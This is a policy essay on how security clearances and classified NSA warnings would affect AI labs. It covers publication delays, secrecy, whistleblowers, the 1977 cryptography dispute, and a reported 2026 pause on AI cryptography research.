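How much prepublication review delays AI research depends on who gets the clearances. Suppose Lab A has 1,000 researchers who write papers in teams of eight, and it clears 20 of them at random. Although 2 percent of the researchers have clearances, about 15 percent of the papers have at least one cleared author (1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15). Most of those papers have nothing to do with intelligence and need no review. But when one does, the cleared author's seven co-authors also have to wait up to six weeks. Lab A could avoid most of these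 delays by clearing people who guard its servers and rarely publish.

### Decisions without reasons

After reading the report, the chief might order escorts for all 90 maintenance workers and postpone an experiment that would move the weights to another building. Researchers would ask why, and they might know something the chief doesn't. For example, an engineer might know that the cooling firm can also log in to its equipment remotely, so an escort won't stop a dishonest technician. But nobody has told her the cooling firm is the problem, so she has no reason to mention it.

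Secrecy also makes bad decisions harder to challenge. Once staff know that some orders are based on classified reports, a manager can hint that any unpopular order is too, and people without clearances can't check. Researchers may tolerate this for a few weeks before a release, but they would probably resent it if it went on for years.

A lab could limit the damage by giving each unexplained rule an end date and requiring approval for the rule from someone outside the security team who has a security clearance. That person could at least stop a manager from inventing a secret reason for it.

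### Whistleblowers and outside critics

The five people who told reporters about years of security lapses at OpenAI are not known to have revealed anything classified. If they had described a classified NSA warning and said that executives ignored it, they could have faced up to ten years in prison. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

Cleared staff have lawful ways to complain. Under a 1998 law, employees of an intelligence agency's contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and then to the congressional intelligence committees. Later laws protect them from reprisals. But if Lab A gets its warnings through a voluntary partnership under NSPM-11, it is unclear whether its staff would count as contractor employees. An inspector general also has much less power over a company that guards its weights badly than over NSA.

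Directors and investors who are supposed to hold a lab accountable would also know less. A director whom the board has excluded from classified information can't judge whether the security chief acted on a warning. Investors can't either, because federal securities rules let a company leave classified information out of its public filings. A lab could ignore repeated warnings and still look well run to nearly everyone outside the cleared group.

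Uncleared employees could still report shared passwords or unlocked server rooms, since these aren't government secrets. The loss is therefore limited to complaints that make sense only to someone who knows about the classified warning.

### Depending on the agency

A lab can't check what an agency leaves out. Suppose NSA sends Lab A ten reports about Country X and none about Country Y. Lab A will prepare for Country X. Country Y may not be trying to steal anything, but NSA might also have few sources there, or find it awkward to accuse a friendly government. This is a practical concern, because the engineer arrested in the OpenAI recorder case is from Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner.

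NSA's two jobs, protecting American networks and breaking into foreign ones, also conflict. It sometimes wants a flaw to stay unpatched, as it reportedly did with the Windows flaw that WannaCry later exploited. In 2013, leaked documents led cryptographers to conclude that NSA had probably planted a back door in a random number generator it had promoted as a public standard. The government withdrew the standard the next year.

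A lab that relies on an agency for warnings has a reason to do the favors the agency asks for, especially after watching Anthropic's fight over its supply chain designation.

### The cryptography dispute of 1977

NSA has tried before to influence private research that it considered dangerous. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. Much of the internet's encryption still relies on this idea. NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but still regarded the technique as classified.

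In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, suggesting that work like theirs could violate export control laws. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) calls this an unofficial approach. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the IEEE went ahead with its symposium and the government took no action. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers if there was a lawsuit. Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarship. A Senate committee had found that Meyer wrote the letter on his own initiative.

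Even so, the letter had an effect. Three MIT researchers had invented RSA, an encryption system that banks and websites later adopted, and had offered their paper to any *Scientific American* reader who sent a stamped envelope. They delayed mailing the copies for months while they sorted out the legal position.

The government then used its legal power to order inventions kept secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. The following April the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, put a secrecy order on it. Davida could have gone to prison for two years for discussing his invention. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, got a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled radio conversations. Both men protested publicly, and the government lifted Davida's order within about two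 months and Nicolai's within about six.

Funding was another source of pressure. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for the cryptography part of his research. The NSA offered to fund it instead. Adleman refused because he didn't want the agency to have a say in what he published.

In 1979, Inman warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined secrecy orders and public cryptography alongside the law that makes nuclear weapons designs secret from the moment they are created.

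In 1981, after talks that NSA had requested, a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise. Researchers would send NSA their papers before publication and would be free to ignore any changes it suggested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, but others sent NSA a copy only when they sent one to everybody else, and the system fell into disuse.

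Cryptography research stayed open, and the country probably gained from it. Online shopping and banking were built on published methods. In 2001 the government chose its main encryption standard through an open contest that two Belgians won, and NSA later approved it for Top Secret information. According to the National Academies, a 1982 review of science and security found that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the United States. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much foreign intelligence NSA lost because the research was open.

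Britain kept the same ideas secret while Americans started an industry based on them. Mathematicians at GCHQ found the essentials of public-key cryptography, including a version of RSA, between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, who had the initial idea.

### The confidential exchange of 2026

The 2026 dispute began with private conversations. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the NSA asked for a pause.

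The companies seem to have agreed with little public fuss. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two people familiar with the matter who said all three had stopped. One of the two said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. The public got its first official warning on December 2 and learned of the NSA's request the next day.

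In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. Information went from the labs to the government, and officials helped decide what everyone else would learn.

There is a good case for much of this secrecy. Diffie and Hellman had invented a better way to protect information, and publishing it helped anyone with something to protect. The labs, by contrast, found weaknesses in protections that people already use and that will take years to replace. Publishing the methods now would help attackers first. Few companies have models this capable, so asking them to keep quiet can work, at least for a while. VandeHei says intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research, and calls the government's handling "smart,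 proactive thinking".

Secrecy about an attack has worked before. In 1974 IBM researchers designing a government encryption standard discovered a powerful cipher attack that NSA already knew about. They made the standard resistant to it and, at NSA's request, kept the attack secret. It didn't become public until two Israeli academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. But in the meantime, other designers built ciphers that were vulnerable to the attack because they didn't know to guard against it.

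Waiting did similar harm in 2026. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a decryption method exists, so each month before the warning exposed more messages. The government had reduced this harm by publishing stronger standards in 2024 and urging people to adopt them. Still, an organization that starts adopting them in August is better off than one that starts in December.

The pause on research is harder to defend than the silence about methods. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the mathematician Goldwasser (2026) welcomes closer coordination with security agencies but distinguishes being careful about disclosing discoveries from slowing research. Adversaries can do the same mathematics, and cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most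 cryptographers without such an interest would agree about the value of this testing.

How long a pause remains useful depends on how far behind competitors are. A Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a pause gains between a few months and a year or two. Like OpenAI's Sam Altman, he supports letting the government decide, but he points out that while the labs wait, nobody knows which systems are about to fail.

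A pause also only partly protects against theft. If labs stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, thieves can't steal the results, but they can still steal the models, and Mowshowitz notes that labs are still training better ones. Country X could copy Lab A's weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to look for those weaknesses. So if officials worry that China will steal this research, guarding the weights should be at least as urgent as stopping the research.

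Secrecy about the government's own role is the hardest to justify. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it isn't clear why officials keep it quiet. Foreign spies would gain little from knowing that the NSA may delay a release. Unless Congress and the public know this, they can't judge whether officials delay models for good reasons or treat a company they dislike more harshly.

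Anthropic was able to be more open about its separate findings on lattice cryptography. It showed them to several outside cryptographers in November and published them on the 30th, together with an independent group's assessment that they broke no deployed standard. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises the group and wishes everybody had waited patiently for the disclosure. Instead, a speculative story in *Nature*, a cryptic tweet and the announcement of the group itself had fed alarming rumors. Neither the outside review nor the publication required security clearances, but this was an easier case because the findings posed no immediate danger. A few outside cryptographers could still check whether the weaknesses that the labs are withholding need to stay secret, although NSA would presumably want them to get clearances first.

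### Labs that are already closed

Labs have given up much of their openness without NSA involvement. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or how it was trained. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some papers by six months to protect its lead. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in a shared office. The Financial Times investigation that Constantin summarized in November 2026 found separated offices and internal monitoring at leading labs.

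Security clearances wouldn't end an open research culture at frontier AI developers, because little of that openness remains. An engineer who already can't enter the next team's office may hardly notice that the security chief sometimes visits the FBI for classified briefings. Most of the restrictions would exist without clearances, since labs want to keep secrets from each other as well as from spies.

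But a company can reverse its decisions about its own secrets. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the demand within about a week. Lab A's board could likewise decide to tell all 5,000 employees about an internal investigation, but it would need the government's consent to tell them about a classified report, even if they strongly objected to the secrecy.

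Someone who leaks classified intelligence may go to prison, whereas leaking a product plan may get them fired or sued. The duty to protect classified information also lasts until the government declassifies it, which can take decades. A company's plans usually stop mattering once the product is on sale. A lab that keeps both commercial and classified secrets could use one kind of secrecy to excuse the other. For example, executives who wanted to hide an embarrassing break-in could say that the government had asked them not to discuss it.

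### How much a small team would contain

Keeping the cleared team to 20 would restrict publication least, because few research papers would need review if all the members came from the security staff. But the number of people under a lifelong duty would grow. If members stay four years on average, Lab A replaces five a year, and after a decade 70 current and former members would be under that duty. Some would be working elsewhere, with colleagues who might not know that a paper could need the government's approval.

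Unexplained decisions would affect many people outside the team, because a rule about server rooms applies to everyone who uses them. A smaller team might make this problem worse, since fewer people could question the chief. Including one respected researcher who understands the models would help, though that person's papers might then need review.

The 20 cleared employees would be the only ones who could be prosecuted for disclosing a secret report, and the only ones who would know whether the lab had acted on it. A smaller team would therefore expose fewer employees to legal risk, but fewer could report a problem. If something went wrong, the cleared staff would need someone outside the company who is cleared to hear their complaint. An agreement between Lab A and an agency could name an inspector general for this role and state that the staff have a contractor's whistleblower protections.

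Limiting the number of clearances would hardly reduce a lab's dependence on the agency, because that dependence comes from the relationship itself. NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further cryptography work to a small team that would coordinate with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Everyone outside that team would have to stop that work. Geo News adds that NSA is considering mandatory clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research.

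A rule like that applies to everyone who works on the restricted subject, and the subject can be broadened. Evan Miyazono, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants clearances for all research that makes models more capable. Cybersecurity and biology would be likely candidates for restriction before the rule became that broad.

Lab A could reduce this risk when it negotiates the channel. An agreement could state that the lab's own research stays outside the government's control, so that officials can't classify it, and that receiving warnings doesn't oblige the lab to stop work. It could also let Lab A say publicly that the agreement exists. NSA might still ask for a pause, and Lab A might still agree, but its employees would know that the company had a choice.
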